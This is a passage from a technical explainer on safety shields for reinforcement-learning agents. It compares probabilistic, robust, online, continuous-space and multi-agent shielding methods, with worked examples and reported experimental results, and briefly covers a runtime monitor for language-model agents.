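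There is usually more than one safe shield. The shield could also let the agent choose the fatal action with a probability of up to 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right, or use any other pair of limits that add up to 1. All of these shields are safe, but they allow different policies, so either the designer chooses which risks the agent may take or the construction method determines them.

The existence proof does not provide a practical method for finding a saturated shield, so Heck and colleagues work towards one gradually. Their offline construction starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of histories and the choice the agent made after each one. The program adds each entry to the list of allowed choices unless the enlarged list would permit a policy that exceeds the limit. If the log for the two rooms lists the fatal action in the left room first,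 the program accepts it and later rejects the one in the right room.

The order of the log therefore matters, and a useless early risk can take the place of a useful later one.

The online construction needs no log. It starts with the same cautious shield and extends it after each episode (one complete run of the task), using the choices the agent proposed. The shield blocks a new risky choice the first time and allows it from the next episode onwards if it fits within the limit.

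The program waits until the end of the episode to update the shield because updating it at every step would be unsafe. Suppose that the agent enters the left room and proposes the fatal action. The program could add that action to the shield immediately, because the shield does not yet allow the fatal action on the right. If chance had sent the agent to the right instead, the program could have added the fatal action there for the same reason. Each shield would be safe, but this agent would reach the bad state whichever room it entered.

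Even when the construction is correct, the limit applies to each episode separately. With a limit of 0.01, an agent that trains for 10,000 episodes may crash 100 times on average without violating the guarantee. Those crashes matter little in a simulator, but they could rule out training on a real drone.

### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on the corridor, a power management task and two drone deliveries. In each task they used an agent that pursued only reward, one trained to prefer safe choices and one that acted at random. The table gives the results for the reward-seeking agent on the two drone tasks, with a limit of 0.2. The percentages are the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

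| Shield | Smaller task (1,859 states): crash probability | Actions allowed | Larger task (87,000 states): crash probability | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.240 | all | 0.912 | all |
| absolute | 0 | 21% | 0 | 16% |
| pessimistic | 0 | 21% | 0 | 16% |
| difference in risk (variant of Jansen's) | 0.240 | all | 0.139 | 92% |
| optimistic | 0.242 | all | 0.586 | 97% |
| online | 0.160 | 54% | 0.197 | 73% |
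| offline | 0.200 | 66% | 0.200 | 74% |

The online and offline shields made good use of the risk that the limit allowed. On the larger task, they permitted more than four times as many actions as the absolute shield and still kept the crash probability at or below 0.2. The optimistic shield broke the limit on both tasks. (Its figure of 0.242 on the smaller task comes from simulation, so the small difference from the unshielded agent is sampling error.)

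The variant of Jansen's shield did best on the larger task, where it kept the agent within the limit and allowed 92% of actions. On the smaller task, the same kind of shield never intervened, and the agent exceeded the limit. A designer could find out which will happen by calculating the risk for a particular agent, but the shield itself does not guarantee in advance that the agent will stay within the limit.

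The constructed shields also have a weakness, because they learn only from histories that occur. For the random agent on the smaller drone task, the online and offline shields allowed 72% of actions at every limit, no more than the absolute shield did. This is probably because a random agent seldom repeats a long sequence of moves, so permission for one sequence is rarely useful again.

Heck and colleagues therefore also tried a memoryless version, which allows the same actions whenever the agent is in the same state. At a limit of 0.2, it allowed 81% of the random agent's actions, with a crash probability of 0.027. For the reward-seeking agent on the larger drone task, however, it allowed only 16%, no more than an absolute shield did.

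The online shield needed a moderate amount of extra computation. On the smaller drone task, the absolute shield handled about 2,700 decisions per second and the online shield about 700, including simulation time. Memory use rose from under 2 megabytes to about 430. Longer episodes slow the online shield down because it has to store and check longer histories. On the same task, its rate fell from 2,200 decisions per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes. In most tests, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 steps of data.

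### Letting the agent divide up the risk

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a different approach that guarantees the limit and preserves the best safe policy. This seems at first to conflict with the theorem by Heck and colleagues.

Their method attaches a number to each state, the safety level, which is the highest probability of a bad event that the agent may still incur from there. At the start it equals the limit. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it must also announce a safety level for every state that might come next. The shield enforces two conditions:

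- The average of the new levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current level.
- No state may receive a level below the minimum probability of a bad event from that state.

In the four-step example, the agent starts with a level of 0.1. If it chooses B, the bad state must receive level 1, which uses up 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Nothing is left for the other outcome, so the agent can only choose A from then on. If it chooses A first, it keeps its level of 0.1 and can choose B later. The shield can therefore track the safety level instead of storing the history.

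The agent starts with a level of 0.5 and has to divide it between the two rooms before it learns which one it will enter. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which permits the fatal action only on the left. It can also do the reverse, or assign 0.5 to both and choose the fatal action with probability 0.5 in whichever room it enters. But it cannot assign 1 to both, because the average would then be 1 rather than 0.5.

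The two results are therefore compatible. Heck and colleagues ask for a shield that accepts any policy as it is and has no information about the agent's plans for the other room. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require the agent to commit in advance, which gives the shield that information. All the safe policies in the table remain available, and only the agent that plans to take the fatal action in both rooms has to change its plans.

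The agent has to learn in a modified environment with more states and actions, which can slow learning. The shield also doesn't work with a finished agent that has never assigned safety levels, whereas the shields of Heck and colleagues work with any agent.

The guarantee also depends on how V is computed. Tools commonly use value iteration, which starts from zero for all states that are not bad and improves the estimate in rounds. If it stops early, the estimate may be too low, and a shield based on it could allow too much risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a version of the algorithm with a guaranteed upper bound on V. They prove that every policy the agent can learn under this shield is safe. They also prove that the reward of the best such policy approaches the optimum for safe policies as the bound becomes tighter, provided some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

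They tested the method in six environments with limits between 0.001 and 0.05, and the shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and testing in all of them. In one, the agent has to cross a field of lava on a grid where 4% of its moves go in a random direction. The direct route is the fastest but too dangerous for a limit of 0.01, and the shielded agent learned to use a bridge instead. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two established methods that build the safety constraint into the learning algorithm, also seemed to learn the constraint correctly but failed to earn the available reward. In this comparison, the shielded agent's advantage over those methods was mainly its reward, along with a guarantee that holds from the first episode.

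All of these guarantees assume that the model contains the correct probabilities for everything relevant to safety. *ProSh* (2025) tracks risk in a similar way for an agent that has no such model. Its guarantee depends on how accurately the agent has learned to estimate the risk, and its theoretical results focus on environments where actions have no random outcomes.

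## What if the environment's probabilities are unknown?

The shields described so far all start from a model that somebody has written down. The shield for the hot-water tank needed only a few flow rates, but a probabilistic shield needs the probability of every outcome that matters for safety. Developers rarely have these numbers, which is often why they use reinforcement learning. If they knew all the probabilities and rewards, they could in principle calculate the best policy without trial and error.

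One remedy is to learn a model of the environment from experience and compute the shield from that model. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) mention several earlier attempts in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Tappler et al. (2022) learned an automaton of an unknown environment and computed shields from it while the agent explored. He et al. (2022) used a neural network that predicts what will happen next, and Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) developed this idea into approximate model-based shielding. Before the agent acts, the shield uses the network to simulate possible futures and estimates how likely the action is to lead to a violation.

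These methods don't need a written model, but they give weaker guarantees. According to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), shields built on learned models generally have no guarantee that holds for a finite amount of data. A shield that treats estimated probabilities as exact doesn't account for errors in them. Three papers from 2026 try to provide guarantees for finite data, and they differ mainly in where the data come from.

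### From samples to intervals

Suppose a drone has tried to fly through a narrow gap 1,000 times in a simulator and has hit the wall 100 times. The best single estimate of the crash probability is 0.10. If the designer accepts a risk of up to 0.13, a shield based on this estimate will let the drone through. But the true probability could be higher, because the drone may have been lucky in the simulated flights.

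Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error around the estimate:

margin = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

N is the number of trials and δ is the accepted probability that the interval misses the true value. This is the first section's formula for the number of simulation runs, solved for the margin. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.043, so the interval runs from 0.057 to 0.143. A robust shield has to be safe for every probability in the interval, so it uses 0.143 and blocks the gap under a limit of 0.13.

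More flights make the interval narrower, but slowly, since halving the margin takes four times as many. After five flights the margin is 0.61, which rules out very little. The interval's width also depends on the statistical method. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is tighter than Hoeffding's in this case. For the same 100 crashes it runs from about 0.082 to 0.120, so a robust shield would allow the gap.

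A model contains many probabilities, and the guarantee requires all their intervals to be right. The usual solution is to divide δ among the intervals. With 1,000 transitions and an overall δ of 0.05, each interval gets 0.00005, and Hoeffding's margin for the gap grows from 0.043 to 0.073. The margin less than doubles, even though δ for each interval is a thousand times smaller, because δ enters the formula only through a logarithm.

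Events that never occurred in the data are a harder problem. If the drone had flown through the gap 1,000 times without a crash, the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval would still be about 0.004. No number of flights brings it to zero, so data alone cannot show that an action is free of risk. There are two common ways round this:

- The designer knows which transitions are possible and has to estimate only their probabilities.
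- The designer knows a minimum probability for every transition that exists. If no transition is rarer than 0.01 and an action has led to the same state in 368 out of 368 trials, one can conclude with the usual 95% interval that it has no other outcome.

Both require knowledge from outside the data. A designer who overlooks a rare kind of accident can get either assumption wrong.

### Calculating with the worst case

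An MDP in which each action has a set of possible probability distributions, instead of a single one, is called a robust MDP. If intervals define the sets, it is an interval MDP. The minimum risk V(s) from the previous section now needs one more operation:

V(s) = min over actions a of max over P in the set for (s, a) of Σ P(s′) · V(s′)

The agent picks an action, and then an imaginary opponent picks the most harmful distribution in the set, much as in the safety game for the water tank.

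The opponent cannot simply raise every bad probability to its upper end, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose that flying through the gap has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Interval | Best estimate | Minimum risk from there | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crash | 0.06 to 0.14 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.14 |
| gusty corner | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| clear air | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.56 |

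To find the worst case, one gives every outcome its lowest possible probability, for a total of 0.81, and then distributes the remaining 0.19, starting with the most dangerous outcome. The worst-case risk is 0.14 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the best estimates. Galesloot and colleagues note that PRISM and Storm can already do this kind of calculation for interval MDPs.

The result is cautious in two ways. Each interval has a safety margin, and the calculation assumes the least favourable values in all states at once, which is unlikely in a real environment. If the intervals are wide, the worst-case risk may exceed the limit even for the safest policy, and then no shield exists.

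### Sampling first, training afterwards

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues apply robust MDPs, which use a set of possible distributions in place of exact probabilities, to the 2025 method of safety levels. The agent assigns a level to each possible next state, and the average of these levels must not exceed its current level, even under the worst distribution in the set.

Suppose the only danger in the gap is a crash and the drone arrives with a level of 0.15. If the crash probability is known to be 0.10, the drone can keep a level of 0.05 / 0.9 ≈ 0.056 for the rest of its flight. If the probability could be as high as 0.143, it can keep only 0.007 / 0.857 ≈ 0.008, so the uncertainty uses up most of the risk the drone could otherwise have taken later.

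The paper proves that the shield is sound, meaning that every policy it permits keeps the risk within the limit for all distributions in the sets. Under some further conditions it is also close to optimal: for any policy that is safe for all these distributions, the shield permits one that earns almost as much reward. (The impossibility theorem does not apply here either, because the agent commits to its safety levels in advance.)

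However, a policy can be safe in the real environment without being safe for the whole set. If the gap's true crash probability is 0.10 and the limit is 0.13, flying through it is acceptable, but a robust shield with Hoeffding's margin will block it until there are about 2,050 recorded flights. With more data, the sets shrink towards the true probabilities and the shield gives up less reward.

The guarantee holds from the first step of training, provided the intervals contain the true probabilities. The data used to estimate the intervals must therefore be collected before training starts. In the experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sampled every action in every state from a simulator, including the dangerous ones. That is harmless in a simulator, but a company collecting the same samples with real drones would have most of its crashes before the shield existed.

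The risk of a bad event depends on both the risk limit and the confidence level. Suppose the limit is 0.01 and the confidence is 95%. In the worst case, one shield in twenty is based on a model that excludes the true probabilities, and that shield offers no protection. Before anyone has seen the data, the probability of a bad event in an episode could be as high as 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05, or about 0.06. A small limit therefore means little unless the confidence is much higher than 95%. Raising the confidence that far takes relatively little extra data because of the logarithm in the formula.

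Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their robust shield with one that treats the observed frequencies as exact. They tested both on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with coloured bombs, and Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples per action and state. The frequency-based shield often earned a high reward, but with a small or moderate number of samples it frequently missed the required safety level. The robust shield met the requirement wherever it could be built. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left the sets of possible probabilities so large that no shield could reach the required safety level.

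With enough samples, the robust shield's results came close to those of a shield that uses the true probabilities. The measured safety rates are less precise than the theorem because each evaluation had only 15 episodes. A policy that fails in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 episodes without a failure, although averaging over three training runs reduces this problem somewhat.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

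Collecting more samples is sometimes too expensive or dangerous. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a dataset that an existing policy, the baseline, has already produced.

In safe policy improvement, "safe" instead means that the new policy should, with high probability, perform at least nearly as well as the baseline. A common algorithm called SPIBB copies the baseline wherever the dataset has too few examples of an action and improves the policy elsewhere. This protects the user from a bad update, but if the baseline crashes regularly, the new policy may too.

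Galesloot and colleagues add a shield to this process. They use Hoeffding's inequality to build an interval MDP from the dataset. For each action, they then calculate the worst-case probability that the agent enters an unsafe state before reaching a target or never reaches the target. The shield forbids actions for which this probability is above a threshold. It also changes the baseline by redistributing the probability of forbidden actions equally among the allowed ones. Without this step, SPIBB would copy the baseline's dangerous actions in states where data are scarce.

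The designer must know which states are unsafe, which are targets and which transitions are possible. Under those assumptions, the shield allows only actions that meet the threshold in the true environment, with 90% confidence in the experiments. This applies from the first action after deployment. The agent has no accidents during learning because it does not act, though the baseline may have had some while it produced the data.

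Meeting the threshold is a weaker guarantee than a limit on the total risk. To keep the computation manageable, Galesloot and colleagues designed the shield to count only the risk from the current state onwards, not the risks the agent has already taken. Small risks can therefore add up beyond the threshold, as they did under the simple rule in the four-step example. The guarantee also requires every state to have at least one action that meets the threshold. When no action did, the program allowed the least risky action and others close to it in risk.

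They tested the method in four environments, three with between 26 and 64 states and a version of Pacman with about 118,000. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times and looked at the average run and the worst ten. The shield helped most with small datasets. In Pacman, the worst ten runs with a shield were better than the average run without one at every dataset size. With large datasets, agents with and without a shield usually ended up performing similarly.

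In Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it, the policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. One would expect this from wide intervals, because an action that the baseline rarely tried looks dangerous in the worst case, even if it is safe.

In some environments, the shielded baseline became worse as the dataset grew. The threshold stayed the same while the intervals narrowed, so more actions passed the test, including some that the shield had rightly blocked before. A threshold that suits a small dataset may be too lenient for a large one.

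The evidence on safety is indirect because Galesloot and colleagues inferred safety from the rewards, which were negative only for unsafe states. A negative average proves that a policy sometimes fails, but a policy that sometimes fails can still have a positive average if enough of its other runs succeed.

### Learning the risk during training

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, consider an agent that starts training with whatever knowledge is available, however little. The agent learns two policies at the same time. The task policy is trained to earn reward, and the backup policy is trained only to avoid violations. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes it and then follows the backup policy. If the estimate is too high, the agent takes the backup policy's action instead.

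The shield works in three modes:

| Mode | Basis for the estimate | When the guarantee begins |
|---|---|---|
| exact | known probabilities | at the first step of training |
| model-based | probabilities estimated from the agent's own experience | after enough visits to every action in every state |
| model-free | risks learned directly, without a model | only in the limit of endless learning |

Goodall and Belardinelli keep the total risk within a limit by giving each step its own threshold and requiring the thresholds to add up to no more than the limit. The proof is short because the probability that something goes wrong in at least one step is at most the sum of the probabilities for each step. The method works for any task policy, provided the backup policy is safe enough from the starting states.

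Dividing the limit equally among the steps can be too restrictive. In the four-step example with a limit of 0.1, each step would get 0.025, so the shield would never allow action B, which has a risk of 0.1, even though the agent could take it once without exceeding the total limit. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also describe a running allowance, from which they subtract only the immediate risk of each step.

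In the model-based mode, the guarantee can require an enormous amount of experience. For a small environment with 100 states and four actions, in which danger always becomes visible within ten steps, the formula in the proof requires trying each action about 157 million times in each state to estimate the risk to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure. Fewer trials may be enough in practice, but the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

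The agent must also collect this experience by acting. If the shield blocks an action early, the agent learns little more about it, but allowing the action risks an accident. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling beforehand. They don't need a fixed number of samples, because they can compute the intervals from whatever data they have and check whether a shield exists.

Goodall and Belardinelli report that, in tests on small environments, the shield achieved the required safety in almost all cases, with most of the exceptions in larger environments. But their main results come from the last 100 episodes of training, when the estimates are most accurate. These results support the claim that the agent ends up safe and are weaker evidence of how many accidents it had earlier in training.

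Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the exact mode with the 2025 method of safety levels, which they helped develop and call ProbShield. Both methods had the true probabilities in this test.

| Task | Required probability of staying safe | RECREG: reward | RECREG: safe | ProbShield: reward | ProbShield: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 | 0.951 | −26.0 | 0.990 |
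| bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.978 |
| coloured bombs | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| small Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |

RECREG got more reward than ProbShield in all four tasks, even though ProbShield can in theory come arbitrarily close to the best safe policy. Goodall and Belardinelli explain that an agent under ProbShield has to choose safety levels as well as actions, which makes learning harder when there are many actions and possible next states. Each method fell slightly short of the safety requirement in one task, which Goodall and Belardinelli attribute to measurement error.

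For larger problems, they combined RECREG with DreamerV3, a learning system that builds a neural model of its environment from images. One requirement in *Seaquest* was that the submarine return to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The agent collected more reward than an agent with approximate model-based shielding and had a low rate of violations. The guarantee for this version depends on the neural model being accurate enough, as did the guarantees for the shields of 2022 and 2023.

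### Language-model agents

The same kind of model can be learned for agents that use a language model to plan and act. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) records an agent's runs, reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, and counts how often one situation follows another. PRISM then uses the resulting Markov chain to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe. If that probability is too low, ProbGuard can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt, which the agent may ignore. In simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, the warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65% and kept about 80% of the completed tasks. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by about 94%, but fewer tasks were completed. ProbGuard was also tested on the driving software Apollo, which does not contain a language model. With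 a threshold of 0.3 on the probability of staying safe, warnings came on average 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation, depending on the scenario. Each driving model was learned from only 30 runs, far fewer than a statistical guarantee would require, so the results show that the warnings can be useful but do not certify that the agent is safe.

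## How large an environment can a shield handle?

The game for the water tank had 602 states, and the largest version of Pacman tested by Galesloot and colleagues had about 118,000. Many real environments are far larger because every new variable multiplies the number of states, which researchers call state explosion. Ten variables with ten values each give ten billion states, and an eleventh raises the total to a hundred billion.

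The standard algorithm for finding dangerous states takes time proportional to the size of the game, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable has ten possible values, a program that processes a million states per second would need almost three hours for ten variables, more than a day for eleven and over eleven days for twelve.

### Leaving out what does not affect safety

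A shield's model can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety, like the heater in the water tank. For a delivery drone, Könighofer and colleagues suggest leaving out the temperature and the location of the goal.

A shield's model can be much smaller than a model of the full environment because it can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. Jansen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that earns a reward for picking up or dropping off passengers at certain points. A program that plans the best route has to record which points the taxi has already served. With 34 points, there are 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, combinations, and the total number of states is this number multiplied by the number of possible positions of all the cars. But the risk of a collision doesn't depend on which points the taxi has served, so the shield's model can omit all 34 variables. In the researchers'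 experiments, the safety-relevant models were at least ten billion times smaller than the full ones.

In their 2025 review, Könighofer and colleagues write that state-of-the-art shielding can handle environments with billions of states. They cite *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), which uses Pac-Man and service robots and calculates risks only within a safety-relevant part of the MDP. That figure therefore probably describes the environment in which the agent learns, not the model that the model checker explores. In Pac-Man, thirty pieces of food alone give more than a billion combinations of eaten and uneaten food, and the shield can ignore all of them. Könighofer and colleagues add in the review that real applications may need far larger models.

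Some variables can't safely be left out of the model. A heavy package can lengthen a drone's braking distance, so a shield that ignores the weight could be unsafe, even if the package seems to matter only for the delivery. The positions of other moving agents usually have to stay in the model as well. On a map with 100 positions, a taxi and four other cars can be arranged in 100⁵ ways, which is again ten billion.

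### Looking only at the near future

A shield computed in advance covers every state, including many that the agent will never visit. Online shielding computes the shield while the agent is moving, and only for states that it could soon reach. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues introduced this method in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) and developed it further in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

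The method suits agents that don't have to make a decision at every step. A service robot in a corridor, for example, has nothing to decide until it reaches the next crossing. The program uses this time as follows:

1. When the robot enters the corridor, the program builds a small MDP. It contains everything that the other agents could do before the robot reaches the next crossing, and everything that all of them could do in a fixed number of steps after that. This number is the horizon.
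2. For each route the robot could take from the crossing, a model checker calculates the minimum probability of a collision within the horizon. The other agents could be in various places by then, so the result is an average over these possibilities, weighted by their probabilities.
3. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the routes that are too risky compared with the safest one. The rule is the one from Jansen and colleagues, with the parameter δ.

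If another agent makes a choice in the meantime, the program can replace its guess with the observed choice and reuse most of its calculations.

Könighofer and colleagues tested online shielding on a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*, in which the snakes collect apples and must not collide. They ran the model checker Storm on an ordinary computer and measured 200 computations for each setting.

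| Horizon (steps) | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| up to 17 | under 1 second | under 1 second |
| 20 | under 1 second | about 3 seconds |
| close to 30 | over 10 seconds | minutes |

The length of the snakes had little effect on these times, although the number of possible positions grows exponentially with length. The method therefore handles large environments well, but its computation time grows exponentially with the horizon, and each additional opponent multiplies the number of states in the worst case.

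Könighofer and colleagues mention a similar task for which Jansen and colleagues computed a shield in advance. This took about six hours with a horizon of only 10, but it produced a complete table, whereas an online shield needs a new computation for every decision. At one second each, 21,600 decisions would also take six hours, and training can easily require more decisions than that.

The main drawback is that the shield checks only a limited number of steps ahead, called its horizon. Suppose a snake enters a dead end 25 steps long, and its opponent then blocks the entrance. A shield with a horizon of 15 may detect no danger when the snake enters, and by the time it does, every action may be dangerous. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring crossings. In one of their experiments, a horizon of 15 prevented all collisions during training,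 but other maps could need a longer one.

The method's computation time also has no upper limit, so the agent may reach a crossing before the shield is ready. Könighofer and colleagues therefore restrict the method to situations in which the agent has an alternative, such as waiting. A warehouse robot can stop at the end of a corridor, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. If the agent has to decide at every step, the method has almost no time for the computation, and the small MDPs become large.

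### Continuous movement

So far, the agents have moved between a finite number of states. A real robot can be at any point in a room and face in any direction, so it has infinitely many states, and an algorithm can't examine them one by one. The usual solution is to divide the range of each variable into intervals, which turns the state space into a grid of cells.

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) does this for a mobile robot described by three variables, two for its position and one for its heading. The robot moves at up to 0.4 units per second and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, so it travels up to 0.04 units per step, plus or minus a disturbance of up to 0.01.

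Suppose the robot is driving at full speed along a line that the designer has divided into cells 0.1 wide, and it is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.6. After one step it will be between 0.53 and 0.65, so it could be in the same cell or the next one, and the model has to include both. If the model included only the movement from the centre of the cell, it would place the robot between 0.58 and 0.60 and miss that it may have entered the next cell. A shield based on that model might allow a collision.

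Including every possibility is called over-approximation. It makes the shield safe but too cautious, because the model records only the robot's cell, not its exact position. In the example, the real robot can't get past 0.7 in two steps. In the model, it can move from anywhere in the first cell to anywhere in the second, and from there to the third, which begins at 0.7. If there is an obstacle in the third cell, the model predicts that the robot could hit it after two steps, which can't actually happen.

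A shield built this way may block safe actions, and the algorithm may find no shield even when one exists. Corsi and colleagues explain that this can't be avoided entirely without giving up safety, because no algorithm can solve such control problems for all nonlinear systems.

Smaller cells reduce the problem but bring back state explosion. Halving the cell width in every dimension gives eight times as many cells for three variables and 1,024 times as many for ten. Corsi and colleagues tried three grids, which divided the area around the robot into between about 8,400 and 37,000 cells. Preparing the shields took about 3 minutes with the coarsest grid and about 19 with the finest.

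Könighofer and colleagues mention two alternatives to a grid. One encloses the possible positions in geometric shapes called zonotopes. The other uses a temporal logic with arithmetic, so a rule can refer directly to a distance or speed.

### When the safety requirement changes

The robot in the 2025 paper explores an unfamiliar area and sees obstacles only when they are close. Whenever it finds one, the safety requirement changes, and a shield computed for the old requirement may steer the robot into the new obstacle.

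The two obvious solutions are impractical. The designer could prepare a shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles, but 400 squares that could each be blocked or clear would require 2⁴⁰⁰ shields. The program could instead compute a shield from scratch whenever the robot detects something new, but a moving robot may not have time for this.

Corsi and colleagues combine the two approaches. Before the robot starts, the program computes one shield for each square, as if that square contained the only obstacle. This takes 400 computations instead of 2⁴⁰⁰. When the robot sees several blocked squares, the program selects the shields for those squares and keeps only the actions that all of them allow.

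Individual shields can leave a state with no action that they all allow. For example, one obstacle may be avoidable only by turning left and another only by turning right. The program marks such a state as dangerous, removes every action that could lead to it, and repeats the search until every remaining state has a safe action. This is the backward search used in the water tank example, but it is faster because the individual shields have already ruled out many actions.

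The combination works because the shields allow no risk. An action that is unsafe with one obstacle is also unsafe with two, so removing it never rules out a safe action. For shields that allow some risk, combining lists of allowed actions would not be enough, because small risks from different obstacles can add up to more than the limit.

The robot also has to be safe from obstacles it can't see yet, so the program treats everything outside the visible area as blocked. This keeps the robot from driving towards the edge of that area too fast to turn away. If the next shield has no safe action for the robot's new position, the robot keeps using the previous shield until a new one does. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot always has a safe action under this rule. Their guarantee has no time limit, unlike that of online shielding.

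The proof assumes that all obstacles stand still, so if a person walked into the robot's path, the previous shield might no longer be safe. The method is also very cautious, and in some simulations the robot got stuck.

In tests on 70 random navigation tasks, adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, and was up to five times faster than computing a new one. This may still be too slow for a real robot. In the model, the robot decides every 0.1 seconds, so a one-second computation would finish ten steps late.

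### Running the shield only where it is needed

A shield that is quick to build can still be slow to run. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield for a simple navigation task in less than three seconds. It contained 1,000 temporal-logic formulas and checked every action, which made each attempt at the task take 31 to 40 times as long as without a shield. It corrected only 5% to 11% of the actions.

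Researchers can reduce the computation a shield needs by finding situations in which the trained neural network is safe on its own. A verification program for neural networks takes a range of inputs, such as all positions in a certain area, and searches for one that makes the network choose a forbidden action. It either finds such an input or proves that there is none, in which case the shield can stay off for the whole range.

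The method has five steps:

1. A fast program divides the inputs into regions and tests random samples from each. It splits regions further until they appear safe or it classifies them as unsafe.
2. The verification program Marabou checks the regions that appear safe. If it finds a counterexample, it adds the region to the unsafe ones.
3. Another program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 in one task, into a smaller number of larger ones. Otherwise it would take too long to check whether the current input lies in one of them.
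4. The merged regions can be written as a short logical formula. (Corsi and colleagues left this step out of their main tests because it made the system slightly slower.)
5. In operation, the shield runs only when the current input is in an unsafe region.

The method was tested on five trained networks for each of two tasks. In Particle World, an agent moves to a target in two dimensions, and in Mapless Navigation, a robot finds its way using only its own sensors.

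| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time with the shield always on (no shield = 1) | 31 to 40 | 4.4 to 4.8 |
| Share of steps with the shield on under the new method | 29% to 45% | 1% to 62% |
| Computing time under the new method (no shield = 1) | 13 to 22 | 1.5 to 3.6 |
| Reason for leaving the shield off | formal proof | random samples |

The new method reduced computing time by 41% to 65% in Particle World and by 21% to 71% in Mapless Navigation. However, Corsi and colleagues skipped formal verification in Mapless Navigation to save time, so the 71% reduction comes without a proof that the samples included every dangerous input. If the samples missed one, the shield would not be running when it occurred.

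In Particle World, the proofs took about two hours per network on a cluster with 160 processors. They apply only to the network that Marabou checked, and further learning changes that network, so the method suits a finished agent better than one still in training.

The method is also incomplete, meaning it doesn't find every region where the network is safe. The first program may stop splitting a region that is mostly safe, and merging regions can add safe inputs to the unsafe ones. These errors slow the system down but don't make it less safe, because they only make the shield run more often than necessary.

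### Dividing the work among several agents

If ten robots share a warehouse with 100 positions, there are 100¹⁰ (10²⁰) ways to place them. If each robot has five actions, there are also almost ten million combinations of actions in every state. Computing one shield for the whole group is infeasible, even if the model contains only positions.

Könighofer and colleagues say that groups of agents are difficult to shield because most verification problems are undecidable when the agents act separately, meaning that no algorithm can solve them in all cases. Researchers have nevertheless developed methods for shielding such groups, using either one central shield or a separate shield for each agent.

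In the compositional shielding of Brorholt and colleagues, each agent has its own shield. If each robot's shield considers only that robot and one neighbour, its model has 100² = 10,000 pairs of positions. Ten such models have 100,000 pairs in total.

The drawback is that each shield depends on assumptions about the other agents. Suppose the robots drive in a line, and each must avoid hitting the one in front. The second robot's shield can calculate a safe distance only if it has a limit on how hard the first robot may brake, and the first robot's shield must enforce that limit. The third robot's shield needs the same limit on the second robot, and so on down the line. If every shield enforces its limit, the whole line is safe, even though no program has examined all ten robots together.

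The shields' assumptions about each other's robots must be compatible. If two robots meet at a crossing and each shield assumes that the other robot will give way, the robots will collide even if both shields are correct under their own assumptions. Giving priority to the robot from the right would solve this, but it might make a robot wait when it could have crossed safely. If a person drives one of the vehicles, there may be no shield to make that vehicle behave as the other shields assume.

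Designers can also divide the problem by opponent. The task in Jansen and colleagues' study had four opponents, but Könighofer and colleagues point out that the six-hour computation covered only one, and that the shield combined the results for all four during operation. This avoids modelling all the opponents together, but it can underestimate the risk, because the agent may be able to escape each opponent alone but have no action that escapes them all, as with the two obstacles above.

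## Does a shield help or hinder learning?

A shield changes what an agent experiences in training, and the agent can learn only from that experience. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which this helps. The agent starts at a junction between three regions. The first is a dead end with neither danger nor reward. The second always leads to the goal eventually. The third can also lead to the goal, but it carries a small risk of disaster. An agent that chooses at random explores the second region in only one in three attempts. If the third region has the shorter route to the goal, the agent may prefer it for a long time, because it learns about the reward sooner than about the disaster. A shield that blocks the first and third regions sends every attempt into the second.

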